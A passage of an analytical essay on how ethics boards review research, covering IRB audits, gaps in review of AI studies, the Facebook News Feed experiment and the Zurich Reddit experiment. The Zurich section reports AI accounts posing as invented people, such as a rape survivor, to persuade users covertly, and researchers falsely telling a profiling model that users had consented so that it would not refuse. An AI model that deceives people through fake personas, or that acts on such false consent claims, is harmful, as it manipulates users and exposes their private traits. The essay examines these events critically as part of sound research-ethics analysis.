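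The recordings are strong evidence of what boards pay attention to because they don't depend on anyone's memory or on members' own view of what they do. But they cover 20 meetings held nearly two decades ago at some of the best-funded medical centers in the country, by boards that had agreed to be recorded. They provide little evidence about how a small college board reviews interview studies, and none about studies that went through expedited review. They also come from a single period, so they can't show whether boards had become more preoccupied with consent or had always been that way.

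Boards look somewhat better when judged by their deferrals, because the reasons they give are mostly about participants. *Some IRBs Expand Their Purview to Consider Scientific Merit* cites a 2022 study by Reynolds and colleagues, which found that the most common ethical reason for deferring a proposal was inadequate informed consent. The next three reasons all concerned safety: too little protection for participants, too little detail in the risk assessment, and too little effort to minimize risk. However, a board that wanted to protect its institution would presumably give the same reasons, since it would not state that motive in a deferral letter.

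### Why the consent form gets so much attention

A signed consent form is useful to an institution in court, quick for an inspector to check, and the easiest part of an application to edit. A retired teacher on the board can improve a clumsy sentence, but, as Lidz pointed out in Relias Media's *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?*, even a cardiologist may not know enough to judge the risks of a kidney study. One board member who heard about his results said that members spent all their time "fussing about the wording". The BYU guide asks members not to improve a form that already meets the legal requirements or fix its small typographical errors, which suggests that some members do.

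The two explanations predict edits in different places. If members edit whatever is easiest, their changes should be scattered over the whole form. If they are protecting the institution, the changes should cluster in the paragraphs on injuries, payment for treatment and limits to confidentiality. The 88 percent figure can't distinguish between the two explanations, but anyone with a board's letters could test them, and this would be an easy first use of the coding scheme. Lidz's example of wording that boards insist on, the description of what care participants might receive if the study harmed them, hints that at least some edits protect the institution.

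The Common Rule forbids exculpatory wording in consent forms, meaning any language that makes participants waive their legal rights or appear to, or that releases the researchers, the sponsor or the institution from liability for negligence. A form therefore can't legally say "You agree not to sue the hospital," but it can say "The hospital has not set aside money to pay for injuries." If the study poses more than minimal risk, the form has to explain whether compensation is available. A coder should mark the statement about injury payments as helping both sides, because it tells participants something they would want to know and makes it harder for them to claim later that they expected compensation.

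So a form can grow more protective of the institution without breaking the rule. Many people in the field believe that forms have been growing. Lidz mentions 18-page forms that people don't read and doubts that they protect anybody. Bloss and colleagues describe consent forms as "increasingly complex and bureaucratic" and blame institutional templates in part, because researchers who follow a template may include passages irrelevant to their study. These are the impressions of experienced people, not measurements. A board could measure its own forms in an afternoon by counting the words in ten old ones and ten new ones, then coding each added passage by whom it helps. If most of the additions concern injury payments, data-sharing disclaimers and the sponsor's rights, the growth is evidence of drift toward protecting the institution, whereas additions that mostly explain side effects are evidence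 of thoroughness, and perhaps of poor editing.

Another objection to reading much into the recordings is that staff settle other matters before the meeting. BYU's staff do screen members' comments beforehand for issues that the researcher could clear up, and an administrator quoted in the article on scientific merit describes an office that sends its questions to researchers first and holds the application until they answer. Members may not discuss privacy because staff have already dealt with it. Lidz and colleagues partly allowed for this by counting only criteria that the application still left inadequately addressed, but a problem solved by email might not show up in the application. They also interviewed the staff and still thought that the committee itself needed to assess these matters. Lidz had no objection to staff handling consent or confidentiality under the chair's supervision,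 which would free the meeting for safety and risk.

Lidz was also "consistently impressed" with the discussions, which he called thoughtful and serious. This is evidence against the idea that boards are cynical and don't take their reviews seriously. It is much weaker evidence against drift, which is defined by a board's decisions, because a board can be serious about the wrong things. He proposes a modest fix, in which the chair keeps a list of the criteria and doesn't move on until the members have dealt with each one.

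### When the institution has something to lose

Evidence about boards' motives comes mainly from interviews. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) approached board leaders at 60 institutions, every fourth one among the 240 that received the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. He interviewed 46 people at 34 of these institutions, for about two hours each. Thirty-nine were chairs, directors or administrators, and seven were other members, only one of them a community member.

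One interviewee told him about health policy researchers who wanted to use the records of their university's employees to see whether lower-paid staff had the same access to health care as higher-paid staff. The university's president and administration refused permission, citing the confidentiality of the records. The interviewee thought the university had a conflict of interest, because it was at risk if the researchers found unequal access.

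This case is hard to classify. Health records are sensitive, and employees might reasonably dislike having colleagues go through theirs, so the university's stated reason would put the study in the group where both sides are at risk. On the interviewee's reading, only the university faced a serious risk. It would help to know whether the university would have allowed a safer version, such as one where an outsider removed the names first. It probably would have if it was worried about privacy, but not if it was worried about the findings. Klitzman doesn't report whether anyone suggested this.

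University officials, not the board, blocked the study, as the Common Rule allows, and the complaint about it came from someone on the board's side. The case is decent evidence that a university will protect itself when research threatens it, but it is not evidence that the IRB had drifted from protecting research subjects.

Most of the other pressures Klitzman's interviewees described pushed boards toward approval. One said that drug companies send more studies to a board with a record of quick decisions, which he considered good for everybody as long as quality didn't suffer. A co-chair compared a researcher's appearance before her board to a "locker room" and wondered whether colleagues could be as strict with each other as a regional board whose members didn't know the researchers. But some boards resisted these pressures, including one that was stricter about researchers' conflicts of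 interest than the medical school and another that had been "pretty tough" on studies from a member's own research group even though he defended them.

Klitzman notes that he did not watch boards make decisions or collect their records. His interviews show that the pressures exist and that board leaders notice them, but not how often the pressures change a decision. Almost everyone he interviewed also had a stake in the system's reputation.

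An institution's interests are easier to see when its lawyers have a formal role in review. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval*, which concerns PARITY, an international study in lower- and middle-income countries, reports that 22 of 67 sites required a legal review of the protocol. Of the 21 sites that did not take part in the study, 11 required one (52 percent), compared with 11 of the 46 that took part (24 percent). Legal review may have kept some hospitals out, but hospitals that require it may also differ in other ways. The sites that did not take part were also less likely to have a board that would waive consent (47 percent against 82 percent), which may have mattered more. This evidence is too indirect to establish a motive.

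### Whether review makes participants safer

A board could attend to the right things for the right reasons and still protect nobody. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, screened 4,234 titles and abstracts for empirical studies of ethics review and kept 198. Sixteen of these discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined these terms precisely enough to measure them. They found no controlled trial of any review procedure, randomized or otherwise. About three quarters of the studies examined administrative processes, and only seven examined research participants.

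Only two of the 198 studies followed anything over time, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in drift. One tracked whether the projects that a British committee approved between 1970 and 1978 were finished (43 percent were). The other counted submissions, approvals and required modifications at a committee. Its yearly counts of modifications by type are close to what the coding test needs, so it at least shows that committee records can support the test.

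According to a research consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, the gap exists partly because harms that a board prevents leave no trace, unlike harms that happen.

Fake applications avoid this problem because their writers know what a careful board should find. For its 2009 investigation of independent boards, GAO gave its invented device false specifications that matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that the investigators modeled it on a real surgical product that the FDA had withdrawn because it harmed people. The application falsely stated that the FDA had already cleared the device for marketing. Two boards rejected the study over safety. The third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously without checking the FDA claim, and its records described the device as "probably very safe". The whole exchange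 took place by email and fax.

GAO also invented a review board and registered it with OHRP. In principle, the fake board could have approved the fake device. HHS officials replied that they did not check whether registrations were true, had no staff to do it and didn't think it worthwhile. OHRP did later add a notice to its website that registration does not indicate that a board is competent.

Coast's approval is the most convincing evidence in the field that a board can fail participants outright. It doesn't show why the board failed, since eagerness for fees, haste or trust in the applicant could each explain it. Investigators could learn more by sending the same university board pairs of fake studies, one dangerous only to participants and one embarrassing only to the institution. This would be the sorting test with the right answers known in advance. In 2023, GAO suggested mock protocols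 as one way to measure boards' effectiveness, along with peer audits and surveys of participants.

The 2023 audit found that federal inspections were too few to fill the gap. OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and at that pace it would need several centuries to reach the country's roughly 2,300 boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021. Neither agency had worked out how many inspections it needed. In 2024 the FDA reported that independent boards, which now review about half of the clinical research it regulates, made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection in the two most recent fiscal years. It also calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times what it could manage. It plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years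 and to set no timetable for the rest. This makes sense given where research is now reviewed, but it gives a typical university board little reason to expect an inspection.

GAO's remaining request was that OHRP and the FDA find out how to measure whether boards protect people. OHRP passed the question to the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, which had advised HHS since 2003. SACHRP (2023) answered that October with a definition taken mostly from an article by Lynch and colleagues. It describes a high-quality board as having well-trained, well-supported members who deliberate carefully about ethics and compliance in ways that protect and inform participants without needlessly burdening researchers. The committee suggested adding that the board should represent the communities it serves.

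The committee acknowledged that little of this can be measured. It called inspections, accreditation and training "proxies for quality and effectiveness". It observed that federal inspectors tend to cite boards for problems that are easy to count, such as missing minutes, too few members at a meeting or a missing element of consent, and are unlikely to cite a board for approving a study whose risks outweighed its benefits. If that is right, a board that wants to avoid citations will learn to focus on consent forms and minutes, and it would discuss studies much as the boards in Lidz's recordings did. The committee saw the same danger in its own task and compared it to schools that teach to the test.

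SACHRP also asked for grants to study the problem. Its possible standards range from training to participants' experiences, but none would compare what a board does for participants with what it does for its institution. An agency could therefore adopt them all and still not know whether boards had drifted toward protecting their institutions.

The reply has produced few results. OHRP and the FDA formed a working group in October 2023 and collected comments from other agencies. As of GAO's latest progress notes, from mid-2024, two of its four recommendations were open and two were partly addressed. HHS terminated the advisory committee effective March 31, 2025. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, OHRP's staff fell to about 10 that spring, compared with about 40 at full staffing. The new total was less than half the number Babb had found.

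Federal attention has since moved to speed. In June 2026 HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to start clinical trials faster in response to competition from China. The law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026), mentions a planned roundtable on IRB reform, with no date, and a planned National Institutes of Health request for ideas on measuring how efficiently trials start. It mentions no plan to measure how well boards protect participants. The planned revision of the Common Rule has a similar emphasis, though HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* also promises to uphold protections for participants.

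One part of TrialBlazer may make the evidence harder to collect. The FDA wants to require a single board to review each study that takes place at several sites, as the Common Rule already does for most federally funded research. This saves much duplicated work. But when many boards reviewed the same protocol, anyone could compare their conditions, and a university that alone demanded protection for itself would have stood out. Under single review, each study has only one set of conditions, and independent boards are likely to write many of them. Klitzman, Appelbaum and colleagues (2020) tried to study how such boards work in *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs*, but the four largest commercial boards declined to take part.

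## Judging university review of AI studies

A review board's letters cover only the studies it received, and a lot of AI research never reaches a board. Some projects fall outside the rules, and others pass a quick check that doesn't make the people they affect any safer. Anyone judging how a university reviews AI studies has to consider what its board did not see as well as what it decided.

### How an AI study leaves review

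The points at which a study can leave review come in a fairly fixed order, which reviewers can follow in the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025). The MRCT Center, a research policy group at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard, wrote it with WCG, an independent review company. The guide is meant for clinical studies, but its opening questions come from the Common Rule and fit almost any AI project.

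A reviewer first asks whether the project is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that tunes a model to predict which of its own patients will miss appointments is usually just improving its service, so its IRB has no role. If the model wrongly flags a patient and the clinic double-books her slot, her wait is the same whether or not the project counts as research.

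If the project is research, the reviewer asks whether it involves human subjects, meaning living people whom researchers interact with or do something to, or whose identifiable private information they use. Suppose a team downloads two million public forum posts to build a model that detects eating disorders. The team has not interacted with anyone and the posts are not private, so on the usual reading the study has no human subjects. But a stranger could use the finished model to guess whether the people who wrote the posts have eating disorders.

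Research on private records also needs no review if the names are taken out. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, in *Institutional Review Board Approval*, a chapter of a guide to clinical trials, note that trials testing AI systems sometimes rely on de-identified data and so need no review. But the MRCT Center warns that someone who combines several datasets may be able to identify the people in them, and AI makes this easier.

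A 2021 study of research on Reddit posts found a term such as "institutional review board" in only 13.9 percent of the papers it examined, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media*. Some of the other researchers may have had a review and not mentioned it. Approval doesn't rule out harm, either. Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and her colleagues had ethical approval for a paper that they later retracted because it had distressed the community they wrote about.

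Some studies that do involve people are exempt. If 500 adults agree to spend ten minutes with a chatbot that tries to change their minds about a tax, the study can count as a harmless behavioral experiment, because the conversation is short, painless and unlikely to embarrass anyone. The reviewer usually notes the exemption and stops there, and no board member reads the chatbot's instructions. The exemption doesn't cover studies that mislead people about their purpose, unless those people agreed beforehand to be misled. But the chatbot can still mislead them about the tax, even if no one planned it.

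A study that stays under review may go ahead without consent if the board grants a waiver, but two of the conditions for a waiver are weaker than they look when the study uses AI. First, the risk must be minimal, which reviewers judge by comparison with daily life. As people meet more manipulative bots, an experiment with such a bot looks safer, even though the bot is just as manipulative. Second, the research must be impracticable without the waiver. Any experiment designed to be secret meets this condition, because asking for consent would ruin it. The board should therefore ask whether a different design could answer the same question.

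US rules require researchers to inform people afterward only where that is appropriate. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst described stricter tests in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other method available, and the knowledge must be worth the loss of consent. Researchers must also tell people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.

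Even a study that passes every test can hurt people who were never in it, but under the exclusion of long-range effects, boards are supposed to leave most of that harm aside. Rahimzadeh and her colleagues think boards may interpret the exclusion differently, and cite an argument that IRBs may be the wrong bodies to oversee AI trials.

British universities are not bound by such an exclusion in federal law, but many have a similar gap. For *Pushing the Limits*, Gold and Purves (2026) read the ethics policies they could find, which covered 22 of 24 leading research universities. Most of the policies define risk in terms of participants and their data. Thirteen mention the environment, but Gold and Purves found that the policies don't specify how much environmental harm should trigger a review. A team could train an enormous model on data that involve no people, use as much electricity as a small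 town, and never have to submit an ethics form. Gold and Purves call their survey small, and they read only what the universities had put online, so committees may do more in practice.

### The Facebook study that Cornell did not review

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on each user's home page, for 689,003 people. It showed one group fewer posts containing positive words and another group fewer posts containing negative words. The first group then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the second did the reverse. Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014 with Guillory, who had worked at Cornell University, and Hancock, a professor there.

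The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. When the public found out about the study, Cornell explained that its IRB had not reviewed it because Facebook had run it independently. Hancock had seen only the results, not the users' data, so the board considered him not directly engaged in research on people.

Cornell's decision not to review the study probably followed the rules. Under federal guidance, a university is engaged in research mainly when its staff intervene with participants, obtain their consent or handle identifiable private information about them. Designing an experiment is not one of these activities. According to the paper, all three authors designed the research, but only Kramer carried it out. Cornell's professor could therefore help design an experiment on 689,003 people without his university having to review it. Facebook, which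 had paid for the work itself, did not have to have it reviewed either.

The journal's editors published an expression of concern that the experiment may not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and the right to opt out, but they did not retract the paper. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued at the time that an IRB could properly have waived consent and approved the study, since the risk was low and asking for consent would have biased the results. If she is right, review might have changed only whether anyone told users about the experiment afterward.

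The Facebook study's average effect was tiny, about one emotional word in a thousand, but it was spread over a population the size of a city. A self-protective board would worry little about that kind of harm. Cornell's ruling is still poor evidence of drift toward self-protection, because any board that read the guidance literally would have ruled the same way, and the ruling did not help Cornell's reputation. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that Facebook later admitted it had conducted the study in the wrong way.

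### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who changes the poster's mind receives a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to take part. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every thirteen comments. The researchers found that their AI did three to six times as well as human commenters.

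404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes some of the experiment's accounts, which had invented identities. One claimed to be a man who had been raped at 15 by an older woman, another criticized Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

Some comments were tailored to the person reading them. A second AI model went through that person's old posts and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably to stop it from refusing. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions.

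#### What the committee could do

An ethics committee at the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had seen a plan for the study in April 2024. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025) reports that the study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization, and the only one that involved bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

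None of this was binding. Swiss law requires an official ethics review for research on diseases and on how the human body works, which does not include a study of political arguments. For everything else, the University of Zurich offers its own review under the *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018). The policy aims to protect participants, but the reasons it lists for seeking a review are that a funder or publisher wants one, or that researchers want one in their own interest, for quality assurance or as a safeguard against ethical risks.

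The committee's rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), let it give a negative opinion or a positive one with conditions. In its statement to the press, the university mentioned only recommendations. But it also said that none of the committee's assessments were legally binding, so a negative opinion might have had no more legal force than the recommendations did.

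According to the university's account in Swissinfo, the lead researcher left the university in September 2024 and started the experiment afterward. The forum's volunteer moderators also said that the committee had seen a design in which the AI argued from people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without going back to the committee. If so, the committee never had a chance to object to the profiling.

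#### The complaint

The researchers told the moderators what they had done only after collecting the data. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the university replied that it had investigated and given the principal investigator a formal warning. It had no power to stop publication, and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the study offered important insights and "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal".

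The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on April 26, 2025, and quoted that reply. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The university told reporters that it would now investigate in detail and that the committee intended to review such studies more strictly, in particular by coordinating with online communities beforehand. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish.

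#### The defense and the criticism

The researchers admitted they had broken the forum's ban on AI comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify this, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had checked every comment by hand for harm and that none had argued for a harmful position. They thought the findings would help platforms defend against manipulation by AI.

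This argument is stronger than outraged critics suggested. People who volunteer for a persuasion experiment know that someone is trying to persuade them, so they may respond differently in a laboratory than people do on a real forum. Also, anyone planning to manipulate voters with AI would not wait for a review board's approval.

But the defense only covers hiding the AI from users. It doesn't explain why the researchers hid the study from the moderators, who could have agreed to it without telling anyone else. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. They might well have refused this study, but the researchers would then have had to look for another way to answer their question, and one existed. OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum to test how persuasive its models were, without sending the forum's users any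 AI comments. A closed test is less realistic, and nobody asked the people who wrote the posts, but it doesn't deceive them.

The importance of the subject doesn't explain the invented rape either, since the researchers could have tested AI arguments without giving the AI a traumatic past. Hurst thought that this detail would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. She added that she might not have foreseen it had she sat on the committee, which is a reason not to judge the members by what everyone learned later.

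Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, and rejected the idea that manipulating people by deception could be low risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab was more worried about the forum. She asked whether it could still serve its purpose if its members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. That harm falls on everyone who uses the forum, including people who never read an AI comment, and reviewers who assess risks only participant by participant will miss it.

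### Whom each decision protected

All three of the committee's recommendations were sensible, and none was mainly meant to protect the university. Two would have helped the forum's users directly. A tester who coded the committee's letter by who gained from each condition would have rated the committee well.

The university's reply to the moderators is harder to defend. The university called the risks minimal, although its own committee had called the study exceptionally challenging. It made this claim before the forum's users knew about the experiment, so none of them could have reported any harm. The claim protected the researchers and the university. The university's other argument, that the public would benefit from the findings, is legitimate, but an institution that has just warned a researcher for misconduct is not well placed to judge it.

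The university protected itself by saying that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that none of its researchers or students were working on the project at the time. These statements are hard to reconcile with the formal warning, unless the researcher kept some tie to the university or the warning concerned earlier conduct. When Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, spoke to Swissinfo, she did not know whether she would have to investigate the university or individuals, so it was still unclear who was responsible.

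The university also refused to name the researchers, who feared reprisals. Protecting them was reasonable given how angry people were, but it left users with nobody to hold to account.

Reddit's ban on the accounts helped its users, but the company acted late. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a commentary in the University of Melbourne magazine Pursuit, asks why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain if it could detect the accounts during the study. In this case Reddit's commercial interests matched what its users wanted. It has an agreement that lets OpenAI train models on its content, and a company that sells conversations between people has a reason to keep bots out of them.

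The Zurich committee's main fault was weakness, not drift. It recommended roughly the right things, but it had no power to insist on them, and its rules gave it no role in checking what the researchers did next. A US board can suspend its approval if researchers ignore its conditions. New members or better training would not help a committee without that power, and a tester who read only its letters would never notice the problem. Testers should also check a sample of finished studies to see whether the researchers did what the board asked.

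Even a veto might not have stopped the experiment. According to the university, the lead researcher was no longer its employee by the time the bots began posting. In the United States, too, researchers who leave a university and work without federal money can usually proceed without its IRB's approval. Their need for a journal, a funder or a platform still constrains them. In this case, the committee's review helped the researchers with journals, because they could cite ethics approval in their draft paper whether or not they had taken the committee's advice.

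### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which started in 2020, uses grants from the university's institute for human-centered AI as leverage before a study begins. It deals with the harms that an IRB is supposed to set aside. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who built it, described its first year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021.

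Researchers who apply for a grant include a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and to particular groups, and how they will reduce those risks. The institute first chooses proposals on merit. A panel of faculty from several disciplines then reads the statements for those proposals and may ask questions or request changes. Researchers receive the money only after they complete this process.

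The panel handled 41 proposals in the first year. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, possible misuse of the results, and data that represented some groups poorly. These problems concern the people the research could affect rather than Stanford's legal risks. The team surveyed researchers who had been through the process, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project. All the respondents were willing to go through it again.

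The 58 percent figure is encouraging for a process that asks for a page or two of writing, but it measures what researchers said rather than what they changed, and the people who ran the panel also ran the survey. The researchers' unanimous willingness to return is weaker evidence, because they have to return if they want another grant from the institute. The evaluation did not compare these projects with similar ones that skipped the review, and it could not show whether anyone outside the university was better off.

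Grant money gives the panel only limited influence. The panel reaches only people who apply for that money, so a professor with a company contract can avoid it. Once the grant has been paid, the panel has little hold over the project unless the researchers apply again. A team that discovers halfway through that its model can do something alarming no longer has a grant condition to meet, which is one argument for approving AI projects in stages.

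Stanford's institute kept the requirement in later rounds of grants, but the idea has spread more easily than the requirement itself. A guide by Rahimzadeh and her colleagues, last updated in December 2025, cites Stanford's work and suggests that investigators describe the risks to society, identify the groups most affected and commit to reducing the harm. Investigators face no penalty for ignoring this advice.

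### New forms and toolkits since 2025

Universities have mostly responded to AI by asking more questions about the studies they already review. In September 2025, Northeastern University in Boston introduced a form for research on people that uses AI, from chatbots that deliver a treatment to software that transcribes interviews. Researchers must explain the risks of bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model generates) and how they will tell participants about the AI. But according to the university's announcement, *New Form* (2025), the form "does not change any expectations related to review". Researchers attach it to an exempt or non-exempt application, so it does not cover projects classified as having no human subjects.

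The MRCT Center's toolkit is much more detailed. Reviewers using it check, among other things, where the training data came from, whether the original consent covers the new use and whether the tool was built for the purpose the study uses it for. If the application doesn't describe the system well enough, they should ask for more information. This is a real improvement for boards whose members have never examined an AI model. But the center accepts that boards may not get complete information about proprietary systems, and a "no" to either of the first two questions still generally ends the review. Employees of WCG, Google DeepMind and Microsoft sat on the task force, but that is no reason to distrust the questions, since most of them would make things harder for those companies.

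The most direct response to the Reddit affair is a question in the University of Zurich's own *Checklist für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), a form that researchers fill in before collecting data. It asks whether a study might conflict with the norms of the community or platform where it takes place. The notes mention online platforms and say that researchers often need to work with a community's representatives. They also say that research can harm a group even if it respects each participant's rights, a broader idea of harm than any in the US approval criteria. Researchers need not follow every local rule, but must justify departing from one.

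Researchers fill in the form themselves, and if they answer "yes" to a risk question, it only recommends that they apply to the committee. The Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022), an older English form, made an application mandatory after a "yes", though it had no question about platforms. Its text and the committee's name suggest that it comes from the same faculty. If so, the faculty has weakened the requirement, though it may have done this before the Reddit affair and so not necessarily in response to it. A researcher who planned the same experiment today would meet a better question but could still decide alone whether to send the answer to anyone.

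The University of Zurich's current guidance for applicants, *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), is much stricter about what happens after a study. Researchers who deceive participants must tell them as soon as data collection ends and explain why. If they collected data covertly, they must then get each person's written consent before using it. A covert experiment on an anonymous forum could hardly meet that standard, because many users would never reply. The rule would effectively prevent studies like this one, as long as the researchers applied to the committee and felt bound by its answer.

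A university would learn more about what it is missing from a simple record than from another form. Its research office could list each AI project that it or the researchers judge to need no review, with a sentence on why. Once a year, someone from outside could pick twenty of these at random and ask who might have been hurt. If the answer was almost always nobody, the right projects would be skipping review.

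### Researchers with no board at all

People who study AI outside universities may have no ethics committee to apply to. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about why their field does so few studies of people. They report that the lack of formal ethics review at companies and non-profits hinders such research, particularly when it is risky. One interviewee, a policy manager at a non-profit research organization, works around this by funding student fellowships at universities, where a board can review the work.

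The finding rests on three interviewees, one from a company and two from non-profits, and the sample included few people from industry. Survey respondents rated complying with ethics requirements as a minor obstacle, averaging 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.6 for lack of time. But most of them worked at universities and had a review board, so the survey provides little evidence about people without one.

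These researchers could pay an independent board, as drug companies do, and the fee for a small study need not be large. But usually no rule requires this, and a non-profit that skips the review saves money and time. Bo and colleagues would prefer partnerships in which companies share their data and universities supply the oversight. But two of their interviewees mentioned the Facebook study, which was a partnership between a company and university researchers, as an example of ethical failure. Such a partnership protects users only if the partners agree in writing, before the work begins, which board will review the whole study, including the part the company runs.

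## Judging a company's review of its own research

When a company studies how people feel after an hour in its app, a good study may produce findings that later help someone sue the company. University boards seldom face this risk, because a drug trial, for example, usually produces findings about the drug rather than the university. Stopping a study can therefore protect a company even when the study would have hurt nobody.

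### Why a company may prefer not to know

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, including research reports, slides and messages between colleagues. A user who sues for negligence has a much easier case if an internal report described the danger before she was hurt. The same report can support punitive damages, which courts award for conduct such as knowingly ignoring a danger.

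Children's privacy law adds to this incentive. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A service aimed at the general public has this duty only if it actually knows that a user is under 13. A researcher who records that a particular user is nine can therefore create a duty the company did not already have. A report on underage users in general might also help a regulator argue that the company knew. *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, used that phrase when he described to jurors how the company treated under-13s.

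The law can reward ignorance, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new feature harms users and, if it does, a 10 percent chance that they sue and win. Damages are $20 million if the company did not know about the harm and $500 million if it knew and kept the feature. Removing the feature would cost $30 million in revenue.

| What the company does | Expected cost |
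|---|---|
| Never studies the feature | 0.2 × 0.1 × $20 million = $0.4 million |
| Studies it and keeps it even if it is harmful | 0.2 × 0.1 × $500 million = $10 million |
| Studies it and removes it if it is harmful | 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million |

The law works well once the company has done the study, because removing a harmful feature is then cheaper than keeping it. But not doing the study is cheaper still, and raising the penalty for knowing about a harm doesn't change this. The company would gain from doing the study only if damages for not doing it exceeded $300 million.

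The example leaves out reasons that real companies have to study their products. A company that doesn't understand its products loses customers, and negligence law covers dangers it should have known about as well as those it did. But a plaintiff who argues that the company should have known about a danger has to prove what a study would have found when the company never did one.

A company's lawyers can reduce the legal risk by limiting what researchers study, how they write it up or who reads it. Some of this is good advice. A designer who writes "we are ruining these kids" because of a weak correlation in one survey has written something false as well as damaging. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, filed in support of Meta, cites a 2023 guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. It is useful to distinguish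 edits that make a report more accurate from edits that leave its readers knowing less.

### What attorney-client privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer secret if they were made to get legal advice. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025), a ruling against Meta, gives the standard justification that people speak frankly to a lawyer only if the conversation stays private, and that a lawyer who hears about a bad plan can talk them out of it. Judge Yvonne Williams quoted an old remark that decent lawyers spend about half their time telling would-be clients that they are "damned fools and should stop."

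A company that studies its own products needs to be able to consult its lawyers in confidence. If engineers discover that a faulty setting exposed teenagers' locations for a month, they have to ask a lawyer whom the company must notify. They will describe the fault less fully if they expect the families' lawyers to read the email.

Attorney-client privilege protects what engineers tell a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so they can't make a fault secret by telling a lawyer about it. It is harder to tell what is privileged when a lawyer helps design a study, comments on the drafts or commissions the work to prepare for a lawsuit. The company can then argue that the comments, the drafts and sometimes the whole study are confidential.

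A valid claim of legal privilege can still keep findings from the people who could act on them. A company can lose privilege by sharing legal advice too widely, so lawyers tend to restrict who sees it. If a report on harassment in a headset game goes only to a lawyer and two directors, the designers who could add a quicker mute button may never learn why children need one.

### From Facebook's reviewers to Google's "sensitive topics"

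Facebook set up a formal review process after the outcry over its News Feed experiment. Two of its employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described it in a 2016 law review article, *Evolving the IRB*. Reviewers with knowledge of the subject looked at each proposal first and could refer difficult ones to a group of employees from several departments. Unlike an IRB applying the Common Rule, the reviewers counted improvements to Facebook itself among a study's possible benefits. A company can reasonably want its research to improve its products, but everyone in the review group worked for Facebook, which stood to gain from the research.

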